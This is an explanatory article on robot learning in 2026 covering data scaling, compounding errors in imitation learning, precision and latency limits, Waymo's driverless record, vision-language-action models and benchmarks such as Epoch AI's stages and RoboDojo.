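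Xiaomi published a more detailed test, also of its own model. It used only 20,000 of the 100,000 hours because of computing costs. The company trained versions on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, gave them all the same further training on robot data, and tested them on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without any of the gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. In this test, prediction error on held-back recordings fell as the success rate rose.

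Xiaomi sees no sign of a limit in these figures, but later improvements take far more data. From 2,500 to 20,000 hours, failures fell from 47% to 25%, or by about 19% with each doubling of the data. If that continued, getting failures down to 1% would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 650 million hours. This is over 70,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure. Extrapolating that far from a few small tests is very unreliable, and nobody proposes to rely on this kind of data alone. Fine-tuning on the task at hand takes much less data. With less than ten hours of recordings per task, Xiaomi's model also reached 75% success on four harder tasks that its robot data had not included.

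*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model, which predicts what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement. To act, the robot tries out many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. The training data came from 23 public datasets and 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Zholus and colleagues kept this data fixed and varied the size of the model, from 22 million to 8 billion weights, and the amount of computation. Their group at Meta and the Mila institute in Montreal is releasing the trained models and the code, so outsiders can check the evidence.

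As computation grew, prediction error fell along a smooth curve and success on planning tasks in a simulated kitchen rose. On a real arm, larger models were also better at grasping, lifting and moving objects. Individual skills improved less smoothly. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights often dropped objects by accidentally opening the gripper after grasping them, while larger models kept it closed. So average error can fall predictably without showing when a robot becomes able to do a particular task. Because the amount of data did not grow, the study can't show how much more data robots need.

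In all three projects, lower prediction error went with more completed tasks. The tests covered a few kinds of task under conditions the developers chose, and no independent group has repeated Generalist's or Xiaomi's. The results are good evidence that robot models improve with scale. But they don't yet support the kind of forecast that language researchers could make in 2020, when some measured trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, compared with less than one in Xiaomi's test of data scaling.

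### Data first, or engineering first?

Roboticists disagree about what to do in the meantime. In May 2025 their largest conference closed with a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published a written version, *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

Rus argued that equations work well only in controlled settings, because nobody can write a model of a crumpled shirt or of a person at the next workbench. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his group added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program. He took this as a sign that robots were starting to benefit from scale, as language and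 vision models had.

On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL said that robotics differs from language in the ways that matter, because real data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT worried about machines that work until they suddenly fail, and wanted models that explain why a robot will behave safely. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that the laws of motion and force are already known, so a robot shouldn't have to learn them from examples. AlphaFold's designers took a similar shortcut by building geometry into their network.

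Goldberg, who chaired the debate, accepts that learning from data will win eventually, but he questions when, and doubts that the public or investors will wait long. He proposes to get robots into paid work now by combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as separate modules for planning a path or filtering a noisy signal, which engineers can test and repair one at a time. The working robots would then collect the data for the next skill. He cites Waymo's cars and Ambi's machines, and Ambi has already moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. He co-founded Ambi, so he is recommending his own company's strategy, but that strategy has produced 22 years of data from paying customers.

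The companies that favour data also have a stake in the answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview on an investor's website, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say that one general model, trained on enough varied data, can run many kinds of robot. Generalist goes further, declaring that robotics is "no longer limited by data". But Xiaomi concluded that data was still the main bottleneck, after more data helped more than a larger model did in its tests of prediction error.

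Goldberg's editorial discussed four sources of data: teleoperation, simulation, internet video and working robots. It did not mention handheld grippers or wearable devices, which have since produced the largest datasets. This weakens his case that robots must go to work before the data can grow, but not his point about reliability. Customers need a machine that works today, and somebody has to engineer what happens when the model fails. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 methods and groups of methods by the main work left to do on a new robot, and found that none had got as far as safe stopping and recovery. They also note that published success rates usually leave out the adjustments that engineers made beforehand. One robot may have needed an afternoon of adjustments and another several months to reach the same score. Unless papers report that work, it is hard to tell how much of the success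 came from the data and how much from the engineers.

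## Why do small errors cost more when a model moves a machine?

Suppose that a robot has a task of 100 steps, that every step must succeed, and that the robot gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes the task with probability

P = p¹⁰⁰.

Suppose a task takes 100 independent steps and a single failed step ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time. Someone who watched a single step could hardly tell these two robots apart. By contrast, a dictated text with one wrong word in a hundred is still useful.

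### When errors multiply

The formula treats every error as final, and many errors aren't. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, and a software agent can run its code, read the error message and try something else. If a machine notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the probability becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))¹⁰⁰.

If p is 99% and r is 90%, the result is about 90%, the same as for a machine that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none of them.

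The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a robot makes no errors on 90% of its tasks but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest, perhaps because the cloth is black and the camera can't see the folds. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its tasks because all the errors occur in the other 10%.

Robots generally have fewer chances to repair a mistake than software does, because some physical damage, such as a broken egg, can't be undone. Even a slip that damages nothing can block the rest of a task. *Recova: Agent-Guided Failure Recovery*, a study of robots that learn to recover, includes a ring-stacking task in which one misplaced ring prevents the remaining steps. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest for simulated household robots, reports that a single failed grasp ended many attempts.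 The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries for the model to copy.

### Why copying makes it worse

A robot's wrong movement changes its next input and can take it outside the training distribution. The people who record demonstrations are good at the task, so their recordings show few mistakes and few recoveries. A model trained to copy someone carrying a full cup, for example, sees thousands of pictures of an upright cup. When it tilts the cup slightly, its camera shows a picture unlike any of those, so its next movement is likely to be worse and the cup tilts further. Errors don't build up this way in image recognition, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph.

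Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the share of steps on which the model departs from the demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator meets. If each step costs at most 1, then

total cost of the model ≤ total cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

T is squared because the model has T chances to make a first error, each with a probability of about ε, and after that error it may get up to T further steps wrong. If errors had no lasting effect, the extra cost would be only Tε.

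| Steps (T) | Error rate (ε) | Expected errors if none has a lasting effect (Tε) | Ross and Bagnell's upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 40 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 100, or every step |

These are upper limits, so the actual number of errors can be lower. In the first row, a model that gets every step wrong after its first error would average about five errors, half the limit. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the number of extra errors does grow with the square of T, so no limit that holds for every problem can grow more slowly.

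They also show when it disappears. Suppose the error rate is still ε in the situations the model itself gets into, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 3, it is at most 0.3 in the first row instead of 10. For a spilled drink, u is small if the demonstrator can wipe the table and refill the cup, but it may be as large as T if there is nothing left to pour.

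### Continuous movements

A language model picks each word from a fixed list, so it can match a person's word exactly. A joint angle can take any value within a range, so a model will nearly always be off by a small fraction of a degree. Ross and Bagnell's limit depends on how many times the model departs from the demonstrator, and these small errors would count as departures at nearly every step.

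Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead. They constructed a family of problems that look easy. The demonstrator moves smoothly and predictably, and the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself. Even so, for any simple model that learns from the demonstrations, the error in at least one of these problems grows in proportion to

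1.05^H × (error that is achievable on the demonstrator's own situations),

until it reaches a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The 1.05 belongs to the constructed problems, and nobody has measured such a number for a working robot.

The proof uses two possible systems with different physics. In each, the demonstrator's corrections keep the system steady, but the same corrections would make the other system drift further and further away. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. It could keep its errors small by doing nothing, since disturbances die away on their own, but then it wouldn't be copying the demonstrator. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random movements and no movement both ended with smaller errors than any of the trained models.

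The result depends on several assumptions. The learner doesn't know the physics, can't practise, and can't ask the demonstrator for more examples. Its output must change smoothly with the current state and ignore earlier states, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state. The demonstrations must also cover a narrow range. The proof fails without these restrictions, which suggests some remedies. Unstable systems, such as a pencil balanced on its tip, are harder because errors can grow exponentially with any model and any learning method, unless the demonstrations are varied enough or the learner gets some practice.

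These are worst cases, and robots trained by imitation have completed most of Holson's household tasks. The theorem is more useful for explaining why plain copying often failed and why certain additions to it helped.

### Remedies

The oldest remedy is to collect corrective data. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, the model acts, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation it reached. The researchers add these examples to the training data and train the model again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

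*Recova* (2026) applied a version of this to real tasks such as packing a pencil box and drawing a mahjong tile, with a person taking over when the robot struggled. The average success rate over four tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%, and separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On the mahjong tile, people stepped in on seven of eight attempts in the first round and on none of seven in the fourth. These are small samples, and the robot practised the same few tasks throughout.

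Corrections may matter less for a model with more training. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, scripted recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But as the main training continued, the ordinary model closed most of the gap without them. The team also lacked the time and computing power to collect recoveries for all 100 tasks.

A demonstrator can provide some of the same information in advance. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's movements can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even if the physics is unstable. The disturbances push the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. In simulated running tasks, this did about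 as well as repeated rounds of correction, or better.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed action chunking, in which a model predicts a short sequence of movements and the machine carries out several of them before the model gets a new observation. They proved that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. Many robot arms do, because the model only sets target positions and a fast motor controller pulls the arm towards them. With fewer observations to respond to, the model has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own small errors.

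Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think chunking helps mainly because it compensates for robot models' short memory. A human demonstrator remembers recent events, while most robot models receive only the latest one or two camera frames. If people pause for a second before lifting a lid, a single frame doesn't show how long they have been pausing, and a model that chooses a new action at every frame may never lift the lid. A model that carries out a chunk of several actions before choosing again can get past the pause. In four simulated tasks, chunks stopped helping when the researchers used artificial demonstrators who acted only on what was currently visible. When the researchers gave models a long enough memory, those that took in new frames most often did best.

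The two explanations are compatible, and Zeng and colleagues accept that accumulating errors matter. But they disagree with Zhang's group about why chunks still helped in a simulated tool-hanging task even though the demonstrator needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training data or a demonstrator who succeeded only about 70% of the time. The disagreement matters because longer chunks make robots slower to react, and a longer memory would let them react faster.

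Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the robot practises, and so trains on the situations its own actions produce. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't apply to such practice, but it does apply to reinforcement learning that uses only recorded demonstrations, even if they come with scores. Simulators handle cloth and food poorly, so robots are least able to practise in simulation on the tasks where imitation has the most trouble.

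### How much data precision takes

Even a robot that recovers well from errors must be accurate enough to fit a plug into a socket. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many more demonstrations a model needs as the tolerance shrinks. They trained more than 100 models on three simulated tasks: inserting a square peg into a hole, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball into a target circle. In the peg task, they varied the clearance between 4 and 10 millimetres.

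At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law of the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance, doubling the data removed about 39% of the failures, but with 4 millimetres it removed only about 12%. Xu and colleagues then fitted a second formula for the number of demonstrations N that a given success rate requires,

log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the tolerance, and m, n and c are constants. As P approaches c, N grows without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. The table puts their constants for the peg into the formula, with logarithms to base 2, which is the base that makes their two sets of published constants agree.

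| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the training sets held a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. The formula is also less certain than its close fit suggests. Each point came from a single training run, and the team tested only five peg clearances and estimated the values of N from other fitted lines. The exact curve is much less certain than the general conclusion that greater precision requires rapidly more demonstrations. Factories often need tolerances below a millimetre, which is tighter than anything in the table.

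Precision can improve without more data, because c depends on the whole system. Removing the camera from the robot's wrist raised the limit from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, while using simpler demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. The program that gave the original demonstrations made two careful adjustments at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance. Its replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were better examples to copy. The careful adjustments had paired similar pictures with different movements, the same problem that Zeng and colleagues found with human pauses.

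These results all come from simulation, and real friction and worn parts could change the numbers. The models also learned only by imitation. Factory robots have long achieved high precision without demonstrations, using equations and fixed positions. A learned model is most useful where the parts or their positions vary. In the peg task, reducing that variation lowered the limit to 1 millimetre.

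### Acting in real time

Language models have become much better at mathematics by working through long chains of reasoning before they answer. A person who asks a chatbot a question can wait a minute for a better answer, and the question stays the same while they wait. A robot can reason this way when it plans a task, but not while a glass is slipping from its fingers. A dropped glass falls about 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and more than a metre in half a second. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers nearly 15 metres in that half-second.

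Chunking hides some of the delay, because the robot can carry out one set of movements while the model computes the next. Current systems can run for half a second to a second without using new camera images. That gap is acceptable for folding a towel on a table, but too long for catching something or working beside a person who moves unexpectedly. Delay also causes a mismatch between chunks, because the arm keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk from an earlier image.

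Some teams combine a large, slow model with a small, fast one that adjusts its movements. Zeng and colleagues object that the fast model usually receives less information and can make only small corrections to a plan that may already be wrong. They favour a single model that takes in new observations often and has a longer memory. But a model with a long memory may learn to continue its earlier actions instead of responding to the scene.

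Stopping is not always a safe response either. Holson told Scientific American that a humanoid without power falls over, and that catching its balance takes a fast, hard leg movement, which is dangerous to anyone nearby, so he prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. Brooks predicts that without new mechanical designs, walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people until at least 2036.

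### Do robot hands need touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that dexterous hands need a sense of touch, and that training robots on video leaves out the most important data. People can find a key in a pocket without looking. When a hand closes around an object, the fingers hide the points of contact from a camera. A camera shows a glass slipping only after it has started to move, but the pressure on the fingertips can change earlier.

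Within three months of the essay, Physical Intelligence's robots had used a key and spread peanut butter, guided by cameras and without force sensors. Sunday Robotics' robot also relied on a camera close to its fingers to roll up matching socks. Holson now considers it an open question whether cameras are enough. He adds that touch sensors are far behind cameras and are more expensive and more delicate. So a company can reasonably choose cameras even if touch would be useful.

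These results refute the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch, but not Brooks's broader claim about human-like dexterity, because the robots were slower than people, used simple grippers and succeeded about half the time. The wrist camera in the peg experiment shows that a robot needs less data when it has better information from near its fingers. Touch might do the same, or a camera might already provide most of the benefit. The most direct test would be to train the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without touch sensors, then compare success rates on tasks where the fingers block the view. It is hard to imagine a robot reliably finding a key in a pocket with only a camera, so Brooks is probably right about some tasks.

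### Self-driving cars from 2009 to 2026

Of all physical skills, driving has the longest public record of moving from demonstration to product. It is simpler than handling objects in one respect, since a car mostly has to control its direction and speed and avoid touching anything. Even so, Waymo took 15 years to go from its first drives on public roads in 2009 to a ride that Holson could buy.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to offer a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a large American city, according to Brooks. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. One accident, and the company's handling of it, helped end a service that had completed a great many ordinary trips.

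Waymo has grown quickly since. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, says its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, with about 3,000 cars in ten American cities. That is about 24 rides per car per day. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had reached 14 cities by September. It is still much smaller than Uber, which completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, more than Waymo would complete in 500 years at its March rate.

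The industry had promised much more, and much sooner, as the executives' failed predictions on Brooks's list show. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla now runs a service in Austin, but as of March 2026 it lacked the permits for fully driverless operation in California. Brooks recalls that "self-driving" originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with nobody controlling it remotely. The current product is a taxi service in selected areas, with remote staff on call.

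Waymo claims that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries. The comparison is difficult to make fairly, because it has to match the roads, the times of day and the kinds of crash, and people don't report all of their minor accidents. It is even harder for deaths, which are rare. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as one death per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing none in n million miles would be

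e^(−n/100),

which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. With five-mile rides and an equal distance driven empty, 500,000 rides a week would come to 5 million miles, so collecting that evidence would take more than a year. Meanwhile, every major software update changes the driver whose record is under examination.

Waymo's known failures mostly involve situations that are rare in ordinary driving. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software because some had passed stopped school buses. Austin schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools six. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, began examining the recall fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made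 significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Roadworks have been harder to fix. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). Several had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California banned the cars from its freeways after repeated incidents of this kind, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It then issued two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, where there had been no collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision that happened after a car obeyed a police officer's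 signal and something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars affected at 4,488, the entire fleet.

These incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many school buses or closed lanes the cars handled correctly. Human drivers break the same rules too. But Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can appear in thousands of them on the same day, whereas a person's bad habit affects only one car. A good correction also reaches the whole fleet at once.

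When many cars share software and must act in real time, the same cautious choice can block traffic, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Drivers there must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Waymo's cars could do this, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm the decision first. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Asking for help had been a cautious choice when there were few cars and power cuts were small. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

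Brooks expects the rate of human help to determine whether driverless taxis make money. Waymo employs remote staff and also pays people around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Empty driving is another cost. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. So a car can drive well enough to attract customers before the service is cheap enough to replace most human drivers.

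Waymo's 15 years are an uncertain guide to how long household robots will take. The project began in 2009, before deep learning had taken over image recognition, so it spent part of that time waiting for methods that robot developers already have. Mistakes that would kill someone in a car at 65 miles an hour may also do little harm when a slow robot with a light arm makes them. But roads have lane markings, traffic laws and detailed maps, while a robot in a kitchen has to handle objects that nobody has listed in advance.

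## What can learning robots do in 2026?

A household robot will come across objects that were not in its demonstrations. Models trained on web images and text contain information about most of these objects, and since 2022 roboticists have looked for ways to use that information.

### How language models came to control robots

The first systems used a language model only for planning. In Google's SayCan, from April 2022, the model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, like fetching a rag and taking it to the spill. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that general knowledge helped by ruling out a placemat as a rag. Other software turned each step into movement. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, took in camera images as well as text, but still gave commands in English and relied on a smaller model to carry them out.

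RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, did without the smaller model. Google's researchers wrote movements as text, so that a model built to produce words could produce movements too. They divided the range of each quantity into 256 steps and numbered the steps. A command then consists of eight numbers, such as

1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217.

According to Understanding AI, the model received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and answered with eight numbers. The first indicated whether the task would continue, the next three set where the gripper should move, the three after that set how it should turn, and the last set how far it should open. The arm then moved a few inches, and the model received the same question with a new image. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

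People collected the training data in three test kitchens over 17 months, steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations. Google took models that had already learned to connect words with pictures and fine-tuned them on these demonstrations, along with some web data so that they would not lose what they had learned from it. It called the result a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions as input and produces robot movements.

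In the best-known test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter next to framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It did, although none of its robot data had anything to do with her. The robot's network had learned to match her name to her face from web data, and had learned from robot data which movements carry a can to a place, given pictures of both. Because a single network had learned both skills, it could use her face to choose where to put the can.

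Google reported about 6,000 trials. In unfamiliar conditions, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-1 had 35 million weights, while the RT-2 models had billions, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of web training from the effect of size.

Training on web data helped RT-2 recognise objects and follow instructions, but Google's researchers noted that the robot learned no new motions from it, only new uses for the motions in its demonstrations. The robot was also clumsy. When it had to put a strawberry in a bowl, its gripper lurched back and forth for several seconds before it barely got the strawberry in. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 before he co-founded Physical Intelligence, was hugely excited by the Taylor Swift test, but he also called it a "pretty pathetic demonstration of what robots could do".

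Part of the clumsiness came from slow control. A robot should ideally get about 50 commands a second. The smallest version of RT-2 produced about five, and the largest, with 55 billion weights, only one to three.

### From RT-2 to the current models

Developers have since made the models smaller and changed how they produce movements. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion weights and needs 73 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk of movement. It uses a technique called flow matching, which many image generators also use in some form. During training, a program mixes a recorded sequence of movements, a, with random noise, ε:

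mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ is a number between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all recording). The model receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movements. To act, it starts from new noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps, five in the case of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

The model generates all the movements in a chunk together, whereas a language model writes one token after another. Flow matching also helps when some demonstrators went left around a cup and others went right. Depending on the noise it starts from, the model can produce either route instead of a path down the middle.

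Small models are fast enough to control an arm, but they have less general knowledge than large ones. According to Understanding Robots, the largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion weights, while estimates for a leading language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions.

Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI assessment, that every leading company working on the hardest tasks uses some pretrained model. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build on image-and-text models, and 1X builds on a model that generates video. Skild pretrains on simulated practice with many robot bodies, and Generalist on recordings of people and robots handling objects. The best evidence that pretraining helps comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with models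 trained only on that task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

Robots fine-tuned on demonstrations are still unreliable. Physical Intelligence writes that demonstrations alone easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. To improve reliability, the company adds coaching, in which a person corrects the robot's mistakes, and then has the robot practice.

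### Epoch AI's five stages

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain sorted tasks into five stages based on the best robot they could find for each, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat a fixed script. The table lists the stages and shows where six of the tasks fall.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
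|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task, with core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Furniture assembly, cooking |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Cable insertion |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Parcel sorting, laundry folding |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose | None of the six |
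| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Warehouse picking |

Rivière and Denain reviewed videos, papers and commercial deployments and interviewed roboticists, but did not run their own tests, so the figures below mix measurements with company claims.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Evidence from unseen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Over 99%, from interviews | Close to human | Thousands of kinds of object, but in stable warehouses |
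| Parcel sorting | Over 95% in a one-hour video | About four times slower than a worker | None |
| Laundry folding | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Five times slower for towels, at least ten for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Cable insertion | 100% for four rigid plugs in one paper, 99% claimed by a battery maker | 27 seconds per plug in the paper, human speed claimed in the factory | None reported |
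| Furniture assembly | No figure | No figure | None |
| Cooking | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |

Amazon's Vulcan, the main example of warehouse picking, is a robot arm that takes items from storage and packs them into compartments. It adjusts its grip to handle both a book and a bag of sweets, and calls a person in the rare cases it can't manage. But it can barely move from its spot and works in an area without people. Amazon could arrange the workplace around the robot, which no household can do.

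The stage parcel sorting has reached depends on how the task is defined. Ambi's machines have sorted parcels commercially for years. Rivière and Denain considered a broader job, in which the robot also turns parcels and flattens plastic packaging so that a scanner can read the barcodes, well enough to replace the person who does it now. Figure's humanoid did this for an hour in an uncut video, but they knew of no commercial use.

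Laundry has the best evidence of long-term operation outside warehouses, though only for simple items. A robot from the start-up Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Dyna's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Dyna says the napkin robot works at about 60% of human speed, but it folded only about one napkin every 100 seconds. If the 60% figure is right, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow. Clothes vary much more than towels, and no company has put a robot to work folding the full range.

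Cable insertion shows how much the surroundings matter. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to attach connectors on flexible cables, which twist and sag. But nobody had tried the task on Epoch's list, which is to connect at least three types of cable inside a cramped PC case. The robot can see little there and has to lead the cables through narrow gaps.

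In furniture assembly, the best attempt was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. It worked with one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. Robots had done more in the kitchen, including making an omelette and frying shrimp, but none had made pasta or a salad. The cooking task also required a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, and no robot had shown it could. Cooking would probably have been a stage higher with an easier definition of the task.

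Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than generalisation, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Over those hours, a robot up to 2.5 times slower than a person can do as much as the person does in an eight-hour shift, but most of the robots they examined were three to ten times slower. Speed matters less for a home robot that works while its owner is out, but the robot needs to cope with new pans, new bedding and rearranged furniture. For most of the household tasks on their list, nobody had shown a robot coping with such changes.

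Some evidence has since come from Xiaomi, whose robot learned four new tasks from about ten hours of recordings each. In the company's own tests, the robot loaded a washing machine in eight of ten attempts and refilled a printer with paper in seven. The better of two other models trained on the same data refilled the printer only twice. We can't infer much from these results about how the robot would perform in rooms it had not trained in, and neither task is on Epoch's list.

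### GEN-1's 99%

Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on average after about an hour of robot recordings per task. That would be a much larger advance if it held widely. At one attempt a minute, a 99% success rate would mean about five failures in an eight-hour shift, which is few enough for many factory jobs.

Generalist chose the tasks and trained the model on each of them, so the figure is weak evidence about tasks or rooms missing from the model's recordings. According to Smartotics' *Robotics Roundup* (2026), the company acknowledges that some tasks do not yet reach the level needed for production, and it gives early access only to selected partners.

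Outsiders have not confirmed the figure. Understanding Robots found that the top American robot models have had almost no independent testing, and that public information about most of them comes from company videos and blog posts. One exception is Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which anyone can test because the company released it openly in 2025.

Generalist and Skild went further in August 2026, when both showed models that could do a task after a single human demonstration. When Generalist's GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it also removed the paper without being told to. Pete Florence, who heads Generalist, takes this as a sign that generalisation now comes from physical data as well as from the underlying language model. The video is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show how often the model fails.

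### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark from a group of universities, gives a very different impression of robot models. It has 18 tasks for real robots and 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with the simulated tasks divided into five categories. Each model attempts every task 50 times, and its overall score is the average of its five category scores.

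The table gives success rates from the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* paper. Xiaomi tested its own model, and Hy-Embodied-0.5 was the best of the nine others it listed.

| Category | What the tasks require | π0.5 | Hy-Embodied-0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12 tasks) | Coping with new objects, lighting, backgrounds and clutter | 8.2% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Precision (8) | Accurate movement, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 5.5% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
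| Long-horizon (8) | Many steps in a row, such as sorting several objects | 14.7% | 14.9% | 23.7% |
| Memory (6) | Using something no longer visible, such as the order in which another arm placed objects | 4.6% | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Open (8) | Following new instructions with familiar skills | 1.7% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Average | | 6.9% | 8.8% | 13.9% |

Xiaomi's model leads in everything except memory. It receives no earlier camera images in this test, whereas Hy-Embodied-0.5 has a built-in memory. This result fits Zeng and colleagues' earlier argument that short memory holds robot models back.

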